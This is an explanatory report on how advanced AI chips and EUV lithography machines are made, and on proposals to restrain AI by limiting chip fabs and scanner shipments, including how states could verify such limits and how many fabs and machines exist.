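# Limits on chip fabs and lithography machines as AI restrictions that can be checked from outside

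## How advanced AI chips are made

AI systems run on specialised computer chips, which companies install in data centers by the tens of thousands. Several proposals to slow or cap AI would restrict the supply of these chips rather than the data centers. Some would limit the factories that make the chips, known as fabs, and others would limit the lithography machines inside the fabs, which print circuit patterns with light. Supporters argue that fabs and lithography machines are few, large and hard to replace in secret, so other states could check a limit from outside.

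Arms controllers call this kind of checking "national technical means", a state's own ways of checking another state's compliance without entering its territory, typically with satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union used the phrase in their 1972 arms treaties, in which each side also promised not to interfere with the other's means. The term does not strictly cover customs statistics and company accounts, though a foreign government can read those too.

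### From design to data center

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia designs more of the leading AI chips than any other company, and Google and AMD design competing ones. All three are American. Nvidia and AMD are "fabless" firms. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, such firms concentrate on design and avoid the cost of building and maintaining production facilities. Their engineers depend on specialised design software. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) listed this software among the inputs for advanced chips that China could then obtain only from the United States and its allies.

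The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips under contract. The dominant foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States also run advanced fabs, and both design their own chips.

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs that a supplier slices from a bar of 99.99% pure silicon. ASML's *Semiconductor manufacturing process steps* describes the sequence. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist), and a lithography machine prints a pattern on the coating. Etching then removes material along the pattern, and a beam of ions changes how parts of the silicon conduct electricity. The sequence then repeats for the next layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process can take hundreds of steps and up to four months. Robots carry the wafers between machines through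 air about 10,000 times cleaner than outside air, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip.

A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a month. Two fabs with equal wafer starts can produce chips with very different total computing power, because a big AI processor takes up far more of a wafer than a phone chip does, and some of the chips on every wafer fail.

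Fabs also differ in how small they can make a chip's features, and the industry sorts them by process node, such as "7-nanometer", "5-nanometer" or "3-nanometer". A nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter, but the names identify generations of manufacturing technology, not the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The standard machines for the most advanced chips resolve about 13 nanometers in a single exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, yet TSMC uses them for products it sells as 3-nanometer.

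"Leading-edge" means the most advanced processes in volume production at the time, so the processes it covers change. In October 2026, TSMC's newest process in commercial production was 2-nanometer, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It brought in only 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter. The 3-nanometer generation brought in the most, at 33%, followed by 5-nanometer at 28%, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026) in a Taiwanese investment weekly. AI chips do not always use the newest process. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing capacity, belongs to the 5-nanometer generation.

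An AI chip combines a processor with memory. AI models move huge amounts of data between the two, and ordinary memory chips on a circuit board cannot deliver it fast enough. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and place the stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right next to the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their memory fabs are separate from processor fabs but compete with them for the same lithography machines. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

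Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC leads here too, with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) that places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a shared base with fine wiring. A die is a piece of patterned silicon cut from a wafer. The industry measures these packages in multiples of the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC now produces packages of 5.5 times that area, 周 reported, and plans a version for 2028 of 14 times that area, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks. A product sold as one AI chip is therefore an assembly of many pieces of silicon, usually from at least two companies.

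Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks. Most of the racks go to data centers that are owned by or serve a small group of American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the AI developers. The chips then become part of the stock, which is all the AI chips that already exist. The flow is the new chips made each year. A fab adds to the flow, and the chips it has shipped remain in the stock whatever later happens to the fab.

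### Printing with light

A lithography machine (also called a scanner) is essentially a projector. It shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics then shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. After each exposure, the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy beside the last (ASML, *Lithography principles*). *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares the process to developing a photograph.

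How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. k₁ combines many factors in the manufacturing process, and ASML gives 0.25 as its physical lower limit. A chipmaker can print smaller features by shortening the wavelength, increasing the numerical aperture, or lowering k₁ towards 0.25.

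The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. For years their aperture could not exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which projects the light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, allowing an aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With these values and k₁ at its limit, the formula gives a smallest possible feature of about 36 nanometers. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nanometers as the size that chipmakers reach in practice, so DUV immersion machines can barely shrink features any further with a single exposure.

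Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines get below that limit by using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, more than 14 times shorter. Their standard aperture is only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength far more than makes up for this. The same calculation gives a floor of about 10 nanometers, and the machines achieve 13.

The shorter wavelength requires a different kind of machine. No ordinary laser or lamp gives off enough EUV light, so the machine creates it from molten tin. A generator fires droplets about 25 microns across, a quarter of the thickness of a sheet of paper. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole optical path must be in a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors,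 each with more than 100 reflective layers. ASML claims that if the mirrors were the size of Germany, their highest bump would be one millimeter tall. VerWey reports that a complete EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in 40 containers.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It also leads the market for DUV immersion machines, which Nikon of Japan sells too.

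ASML's latest EUV generation, "High-NA", raises the numerical aperture to 0.55 and lowers the theoretical minimum feature size to about 6 nanometers. Today's AI chips do not depend on High-NA, which chipmakers have only begun to adopt. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel had started using it on some layers of a PC processor in high-volume production. Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC in 2030 or 2031.

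Each layer of a chip has its own pattern and needs its own exposure, so the wafer returns to lithography for each one. VerWey reports that the process repeats dozens of times before the circuit is complete, and ASML says a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Some layers need several exposures (multi-patterning) because their features are finer than one exposure can print. Chipmakers reserve EUV for the critical layers with the smallest features and print the rest with DUV, so a leading-edge fab needs both kinds of machine.

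Because each wafer passes through the lithography machines many times, a fab's capacity also depends on how many machines it has. ASML's current standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, can process up to 230 wafers an hour, or about 165,000 exposures in a 30-day month of nonstop operation. If a chip needs 20 EUV exposures, a round number used for illustration, one machine could support a little over 8,000 wafer starts a month. Real output is lower because machines stop for maintenance and a delay at any other tool holds up the line.

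### Building and filling a fab

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts" (remarks reproduced by SemiWiki). Full output therefore comes three to five years after construction starts.

The time needed to build a fab depends heavily on location. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports an estimate from Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, of around 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and crews do not work around the clock. TSMC's own projects fit these estimates. It broke ground on its third Arizona fab in April 2025 and expects output in 2028 at the earliest. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first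 half of 2028.

Once a fab's building is finished, crews still have to install and tune the tools, which takes hours or days for most tools and much longer for lithography machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, getting the first group of tools to work together then takes months. In October 2026, the building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete, tools were being installed, and the company expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reported this from TSMC's quarterly call, where Wei also said that nearly 25 construction projects were under way worldwide, including packaging plants.

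A new fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Recent leading-edge fabs in the United States cost more. TSMC is investing $65 billion in its first three Arizona fabs, according to Focus Taiwan, or about $22 billion each. American construction costs explain part of the difference, but they cannot explain a very large part because the building accounts for well under half of the total. TSMC has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for capital spending across all its projects in 2026.

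ASML publishes no price list for EUV machines, but its sales figures allow a fair estimate. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 of them standard and four High-NA, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts that year's EUV system revenue at €11.6 billion, an average of about €240 million per machine. The average was almost the same in the third quarter of 2026, when 17 machines brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million (roughly $270 million) each.

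High-NA machines pull the average up. They cost more than €350 million each according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, and up to $400 million according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Excluding four of them from the 2025 total, at €350 million each, leaves an average of about €230 million for a standard machine. Tom's Hardware has also given a much lower price of roughly $180 million for the NXE:3800E. The estimate from sales is more reliable because it is based on what customers paid, although it averages over different models and options. Early EUV machines sold for around €100 million to €120 million, and prices are still rising. ASML has concluded price talks with its main customers, and the increases will begin to show in its revenue during 2027.

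## The proposed limits and the argument for them

### From a 2012 essay to a draft treaty

The idea of restraining AI by regulating chip factories, or fabs, predates today's AI industry. In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern published *Slowing Moore's Law*, named for the trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years. The essay was mainly about emulating human brains on computers, which would take enormous computing power. Gwern argued that governments could delay this by regulating fabs, because the chip industry's many inputs and countless products were connected by a few very expensive factories. Fewer than 14 companies then did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and even small accidents could disrupt it. In December 2010 the power supply to one Toshiba memory fab faltered for less than a tenth of a second, and an analyst estimated that this cut that quarter's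 world output of flash memory by 7.5%.

Gwern later found that another writer, Berglas, had already proposed a moratorium on faster computers. Berglas had since given up the idea because he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

A decade later the idea reached a general political audience. Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, complained that people worried about AI had long told policymakers to worry more without telling them what to do. Regulating only American laboratories might hand the lead to Chinese ones, and nobody knew how to regulate every AI researcher in the world. Yglesias saw ASML as a possible point of control, since it had spent 17 years and $9 billion developing EUV and had no competitor. The proposed target had thus narrowed from Gwern's group of 14 companies to a single supplier. The campaign group PauseAI makes the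 same point in *Building the Pause Button* and adds that EUV machines have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded.

Detailed proposals came in 2025, many of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed the tools that governments would need for a halt and sketched several plans that use them. One plan, the "Chip Production Moratorium", would pause production of new AI computing hardware worldwide. The paper claims that rival states could verify this independently "with ease", because they would only need to confirm that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. The paper also allows for one state to impose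 the moratorium alone as a last resort.

Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that includes a cap on the production of high-performance AI chips. Governments would agree on national quotas and license chipmakers to produce within them, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs.

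MIRI's most complete proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is milder than the moratorium MIRI also proposes. It contains a full draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centers. Chip production would continue, but inspectors would track every AI chip from the fab to the data center. Production would halt only at facilities where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, whereas equipment transfers would need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. In effect, ASML would need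 both governments' permission to send a scanner to TSMC.

The draft does not scrap the chip supply chain. If it did, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter warning time to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and enforcement to compensate.

In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz calls for a full halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for data centers that train AI. States would enforce it through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with the fabs. He argues that nobody can verify limits on software, and that data centers are easier to hide than fabs. MIRI's researchers think large data centers are also hard to hide.

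The most recent proposals treat a halt as one option among several. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reserves a production halt for the worst case and describes it as feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. In the Netherlands, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed that ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* that their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture.

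### Five possible limits

These proposals use words like "halt", "cap" and "control" for different rules. At least five limits are possible, and outsiders would have to count different things to check them.

| Limit | Unit | Can outsiders count it? | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new fabs | Leading-edge fab buildings | Mostly, while construction is under way | Starting or extending a fab after the cut-off date |
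| Ceiling on EUV machines | Machines installed in each country's fabs | Indirectly, by adding up deliveries | Installing a machine that takes the total above the ceiling |
| Ceiling on wafer starts | Wafers that leading-edge lines begin each month | No, they can only estimate | Starting more wafers than the quota allows |
| Ban on machine shipments | EUV machines delivered to any fab | Mostly, from trade records and company accounts | Any delivery, whole or in parts |
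| Verified shutdown | Listed fabs that still process wafers | Yes if the whole site closes, hardly if part of it does | Processing wafers at a listed fab |

**No new fabs.** This rule freezes the number of fabs but doesn't limit their output. It needs a clause for projects already under way. TSMC alone has many sites under construction, and if all current projects may finish, capacity will keep growing for years after the treaty enters into force. The rule must also cover extensions and conversions, or a chipmaker could re-equip an old fab for a newer process. Outsiders can see a large building go up, but they may not know whether it will make leading-edge chips or older ones until the tools arrive. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for spotting new fabs as highly ready, meaning that no technical hurdle remains.

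One proposed limit is a **ceiling on installed EUV machines**, either in each country or worldwide. Satellites cannot count the machines because they stand inside buildings, but ASML is the only seller, so outsiders can add up its deliveries and subtract the machines that owners have retired. A worldwide ceiling is easier to check because the location of each machine does not matter. Under either version, owners would have to destroy retired machines or hand them over, since a fab could otherwise store an old scanner and restart it later. Machines also differ in speed, so a fab that replaces an early model with the latest one prints more wafers under the same ceiling. A careful treaty would count exposures per hour instead of machines, and would have to include upgrades that ASML's engineers carry out on site. The register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would also track key parts,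 including the mirrors and lasers.

**A ceiling on wafer starts** is the closest of the five limits to what the supporters care about, but the hardest for outsiders to check. A fab running at 90% of its capacity looks the same from above as one running at 100%. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which auditors and international inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data. This requires access inside the fab. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI catalogue, likewise relies on inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees to confirm a fab's capacity and find unauthorized production.

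A small error in this count could hide a lot of computing power. Suppose a fab with a quota of 20,000 wafers a month secretly starts 22,000. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, so if half of them work, the extra 2,000 wafers yield 60,000 processors a month. Knaan Harpaz puts the minimum for frontier training at 50,000. The extra processors would all still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so inspectors at the plants that supply these would have a second chance to notice.

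A ban on lithography machine shipments is the simplest limit to state because the permitted number is zero. An observer needs to find only one delivery to establish a violation. EUV machines are so large that a delivery is hard to disguise, though the ban must also cover machines shipped in pieces as "spare parts". Existing machines would keep running, and their owners could still raise output by improving yields and reducing downtime. Whether ASML may keep servicing those machines is a separate decision. A ban that includes service and parts would gradually reduce production, while one that exempts them would only stop growth in the number of machines.

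A selective version of this ban already exists. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), export controls by the United States and its allies have kept EUV machines out of China, although Chinese firms make AI chips with older DUV immersion tools. Maheshwari and Barten's proposal is also selective, since it sorts buyers by their conduct. A selective ban is harder to verify than a general one because approved buyers still receive machines, so observers have to establish who ends up with each one.

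**Verified shutdown.** The parties list particular fabs and shut them down. Barnett and colleagues suggest checking this with satellite images and electricity monitoring, and again rate the technology as highly ready. They give only a medium rating to inspections that would hold a working fab to a maximum number of chips or to authorized designs. An empty car park and a dead power line are strong evidence that a site has closed, but a partial shutdown is much harder to verify. If a company stops making AI chips but keeps making phone processors in the same building, the traffic, heat and power use may hardly change. Even a fully idle fab may draw considerable power if its owner keeps the cleanroom running to protect the tools for a restart. The treaty would have to say whether the owner may do this, since it also determines how quickly the fab could return to production.

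### What SALT I counted

Arms controllers faced a similar choice in 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's nuclear warheads, but neither could count warheads from outside, and missiles could be kept in warehouses. Launch silos were easier to count because they are large holes in the ground that take many months to dig, stay in place, and show up in satellite photographs. The SALT I agreement on offensive weapons therefore froze launchers. It prohibited both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972, and from deliberately hiding things from each other's satellites. It did not provide for inspectors on either side's territory. Inspectors began visiting missile sites only under a 1987 treaty.

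The rule on silos is worded almost the same as a "no new fabs" rule, and it shows the weakness of limiting only what is visible. In 1970 the United States began deploying a missile that carried three warheads, each with its own target, and the Soviet Union followed. Both sides obeyed the limit on launchers while adding thousands of warheads during the decade. Under a limit on fabs, chipmakers can likewise keep getting more computing out of each wafer, as they have for decades.

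The comparison makes fab limits look better than they are in one respect. A missile is of little use without a launcher, so limiting launchers also limited the missiles that either side could fire at short notice. Chips, however, keep working without the fab that made them, whichever of the five limits applies.

SALT I is still a useful precedent because it was an agreement between enemies, and neither had to trust the other or admit its inspectors. Both judged that a limit they could verify was better than one they couldn't, even if it applied to an imperfect unit. Supporters of fab limits make the same judgment.

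### The argument in five steps

The case for fab limits runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Making those chips takes a small number of fabs and lithography machines.
3. Other states can observe the fabs and the machines.
4. No state can build a secret replacement before others notice and respond.
5. Therefore a limit on fabs or machines puts a limit on the computing available to AI.

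The first premise is sound today but may weaken. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a task that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 400 in five years. This is why their treaty also restricts AI research. Four months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that a moratorium on chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades without any restriction on research, if it began soon enough. Three people worked on both papers. If algorithms continue to improve at the estimated rate, the later position is much easier to defend. Knaan Harpaz concedes that models that improve by "thinking longer" on ordinary hardware could also escape a limit on new AI chips.

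*How to Catch a GPU* and similar proposals support the second premise by citing the dominance of TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers. That dominance is real for the best chips, but the premise has to hold for every chip good enough for frontier AI, and Chinese production without EUV puts that in doubt.

The third premise combines two claims that need different evidence. Satellites can show fabs because they are buildings, but lithography machines are products, and the evidence for them is mostly paperwork. That paperwork comes from ASML, its customers and their governments, so a rival has to trust it or find ways to check it.

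The fourth premise concerns secrecy, and Gwern's essay is still one of the fuller treatments of it. Gwern expected that a competitive fab's special construction, scale, water use and power demand would reveal it, and compared fabs with goods that people do produce secretly. Most illegal drugs come from small, simple laboratories that use processes about a century old. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. In the 1940s many people expected dozens of countries to acquire them, yet only a handful have. The later ones mostly built crude bombs, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is practical skill that only experienced engineers have. Gwern concluded that governments can suppress a cutting-edge technology far more easily than an old and simple one.

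*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also supports these limits. It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain for AI chips. That is plausible for a country that starts from nothing and builds an exact copy. A country that already has fabs, engineers and older scanners starts much further along, and it may settle for a less advanced supply chain.

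A limit on chips could fail even if the fourth premise is entirely true. Gwern gives the example of counterfeit electronics, which come from legitimate factories running extra shifts when they are supposedly idle, rather than from hidden factories. A state that wanted to break the limit would probably do the same, because overproducing at a declared fab would be far cheaper than building a second one in a mountain. Overproduction is a serious problem for a ceiling on wafer starts or a partial shutdown, but it hardly affects a ban on shipments or a complete shutdown, because neither permits any activity of the same kind that could conceal a violation.

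The conclusion also has two weaknesses. A limit on fabs or machines restrains only the production of new chips, so the total number can keep growing unless production stops. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, for which they rely on sanctions and, ultimately, on disrupting the violator's AI development. Gwern doubted that states would go so far, and was almost certain that none would ever bomb a fab to delay AI. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, when the danger was much clearer than the danger from AI was in 2012.

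If the argument's premises hold, fab limits give other states time to respond to an open violation. Anyone who openly breaks the limits still needs years to build and equip a new fab, whereas a state that breaks a limit on how it uses existing chips could start a prohibited training run the same day.

### The cost to other chip users

Fabs that make AI chips also make chips for phones and laptops, and EUV machines print memory for nearly every kind of computer. Gwern expected that a limit would keep processing power expensive for everyone and would do the most harm to cheap embedded chips and to poorer countries, where slower growth leads to more deaths. Knaan Harpaz proposes a narrower halt that covers only AI chips, but still estimates that it would cost trillions of dollars, because weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific computing use the same processors.

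The limits would hurt cars less directly than phones. Most of the chips in a car are made with older processes that do not need EUV, so none of the five limits would affect the fabs that make them. But cars also need memory, which is already in short supply. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, data centers are forecast to account for 70% of all demand for memory chips in 2026, and the largest cloud companies have signed long-term contracts that give them priority at premium prices.

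Those contracts suggest that a simple cap could restrict the wrong buyers. If governments limit the total number of wafers or machines and let the market divide the output, the chips will go to the buyers who pay most, currently AI companies. Phone and car makers would run short first, and AI computing might barely slow down until they had given up most of their share. A cap meant to restrain AI therefore also needs a rule about who gets the chips.

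Supporters reply that governments can single out AI chips. The companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that AI chips differ enough from phone chips for monitors to confirm that a fab makes only phone chips. A halt on AI chips alone could even help other buyers by freeing capacity for them. This is a good answer to the objection about cost, but it gives up much of the appeal of fab limits, which is that rivals can check them from outside. Satellites cannot show which design a fab is printing, so to spare phones and cars, the parties would have to let inspectors into highly secretive factories.

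### Who gains from a freeze

A freeze on capacity also preserves the current ranking of the states that have it. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have the leading-edge fabs, and China has no EUV machines. Gwern thought China was very unlikely to agree to any such plan, because its government's main mandate was economic growth and its leaders regarded international agreements as tools of a system stacked against them. They also felt entitled to develop as the West had, as they had argued over carbon emissions.

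Knaan Harpaz draws the opposite conclusion from China's weakness. He cites estimates that China is two to three generations behind in AI chips, and argues that a state losing a race should welcome a freeze that keeps the gap manageable. This argument holds only if Chinese leaders expect the gap to widen. If they believe they are catching up, a freeze would keep them from taking the lead. American leaders would risk a lead they already have, and Scher and colleagues list its loss among the drawbacks of their treaty.

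The balance also depends on which limit the parties choose. A general ban on EUV shipments would take nothing from China that it has now, and would extend to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States a rule that so far applies mainly to China. A ban on new fabs would burden China more, since it would have to stop building while the leaders kept the fabs they have. A complete shutdown of leading-edge fabs would hurt the leaders most, though they would keep their much larger stock of chips. Negotiators could combine limits to spread the losses, for example by pairing a shipment ban with some permitted construction in China.

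Past treaties suggest that states will accept an unequal freeze for a while. SALT I left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States accepted this because it led in bombers and in multiple warheads, which the agreement did not count. But Congress immediately asked that future treaties set equal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan accepted the ratio, came to resent it, and withdrew at the end of 1936.

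The usual remedy is to offer benefits to the states that the limits would leave at a disadvantage. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar bargain for chips, in which only countries that accept verified safety rules may buy large quantities of the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and giving China the same veto as the United States. Such offers may well attract countries that have no chip industry to lose. But China wants to make its own chips, and a promise that others will sell them is worth less to it because the United States and its allies have already cut off its supply of chipmaking machines.

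## How many fabs and EUV machines exist, and how much computing they represent

The argument for these limits depends on there being few fabs and machines to watch. Leading-edge processors still come from few fabs, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make them in volume. All three began mass production of 2-nanometer chips in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *ASML's High-NA EUV for 2027-28* (2026). The table lists their sites for processors of the 5-nanometer generation or newer, which include the AI chips of Nvidia and its American rivals.

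| Company | Sites in volume production | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan: Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung. United States: Phoenix, Arizona (first fab) | Second and third fabs in Phoenix; another fab in Tainan; possibly a 3-nanometer fab in Japan |
| Samsung | South Korea: Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek | United States: Taylor, Texas |
| Intel | United States: Chandler, Arizona. Ireland: Leixlip | United States: New Albany, Ohio, which Intel has delayed to about 2030 |
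| Rapidus | None | Japan: Chitose, which has a pilot line and plans volume production in 2027 |

Eight leading-edge sites are in production: three in Taiwan, two in South Korea, two in the United States and one in Ireland. Intel also has a development fab in Oregon that can make chips for sale. Intel's Irish site runs an older process than its Arizona one, so a strict definition of "leading-edge" would exclude Ireland.

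The number of fabs is larger if a treaty counts each building separately. TSMC's Tainan site is a row of buildings completed in phases, several of them as big as another company's whole fab. Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* gives a projection of 59 fabs with EUV machines by 2030, almost double the number when the article appeared. A limit on fabs therefore needs to define "fab", because the definition could change the total severalfold.

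Conversions of older fabs also complicate the count. In *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, LaPedus (2026) quotes an analyst at the bank TD Cowen who says TSMC is converting some 28-nanometer capacity at its Fab 15 in Taiwan to 3-nanometer. A list of existing leading-edge sites would miss Fab 15 until TSMC finished the work.

### Memory fabs

Including the memory fabs that use EUV raises the count from eight sites to about twelve. SK Hynix has EUV machines at Icheon and is bringing its Cheongju fab to full operation, according to TrendForce. Micron has them in Taiwan and Japan. Samsung adds no new sites because it makes memory at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, which are already counted. SK Hynix plans to open the first cleanroom at another large site, in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2027.

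The effect on the number of machines is bigger. SK Hynix had about 20 in September 2025, including research machines, according to van Gerven (2025), in *SK Hynix to double EUV capacity with 20 new units*. It has since placed an $8 billion order, which an analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines* estimates will cover about 30 machines through the end of 2027. Micron started with almost none, but Castellano (2026), in *ASML May Benefit More From the AI Memory War Than TSMC*, expects it to buy eight a year by 2027, up from one in 2023. Early in 2026, memory makers ordered more from ASML than processor makers did for the first time, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

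A treaty that covered only processor fabs would leave the EUV machines in memory fabs uncounted, although the same models can print processors. It would also leave out the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which most leading AI chips need. Counting memory fabs takes the parties little extra effort, and there is no good reason to omit them.

### What ASML counts and what it plans to build

ASML told American officials that 314 EUV machines are in use worldwide and another 26 have been decommissioned. According to Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, the company gave these figures in a document written to rebut the suspicion that one of its machines had reached China. The sum, 340, matches the total in The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* from July 2026, but that total also comes from ASML, so it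 is not independent confirmation. As a rough outside check, Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that the industry had 250 to 300.

A few of the newest machines are High-NA models. Ten were running at four customers by September 2026, and ASML was shipping or installing three more, according to TrendForce (2026).

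ASML recorded sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*, but it plans to grow much faster. In July 2026, ASML (2026) announced capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would mean roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, ASML had concluded that even this would not meet demand, and it was studying a larger increase for 2028.

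These plans already exceed a forecast by Patel that looked high in the spring. He expected ASML to make only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded its supply chain very aggressively, because its suppliers would limit production. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors and lenses, which Zeiss makes by methods close to craft work, and Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people there have the skills. Suppliers this specialised may still keep ASML from meeting its targets.

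If ASML meets them, about 350 machines will be in use at the end of 2026, 435 a year later and 545 at the end of 2028. This assumes that half of this year's machines had arrived by June and that owners retire few old ones. The total would grow by about a quarter each year, so governments that took two years to negotiate a ceiling would have to set it more than 50% higher or order owners to switch machines off.

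TSMC has the largest share of EUV machines. In 2020 it estimated that it had about half of all active machines and had produced 60% of all EUV wafers (Cutress 2020, *TSMC*). The TD Cowen analyst expects TSMC to get 38 machines in 2027, fewer than the roughly 45 it would like, out of 88 new machines in total (43%).

### From one machine to chips and megawatts

The number of machines says little about AI until it is translated into computing. The first step is to work out how many wafers one machine can support:

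wafers per year = wafers per hour × working hours per year ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine. Multiplying the result by the number of good chips per wafer gives chips per year. If the chip is an H100, this figure is already in H100-equivalents.

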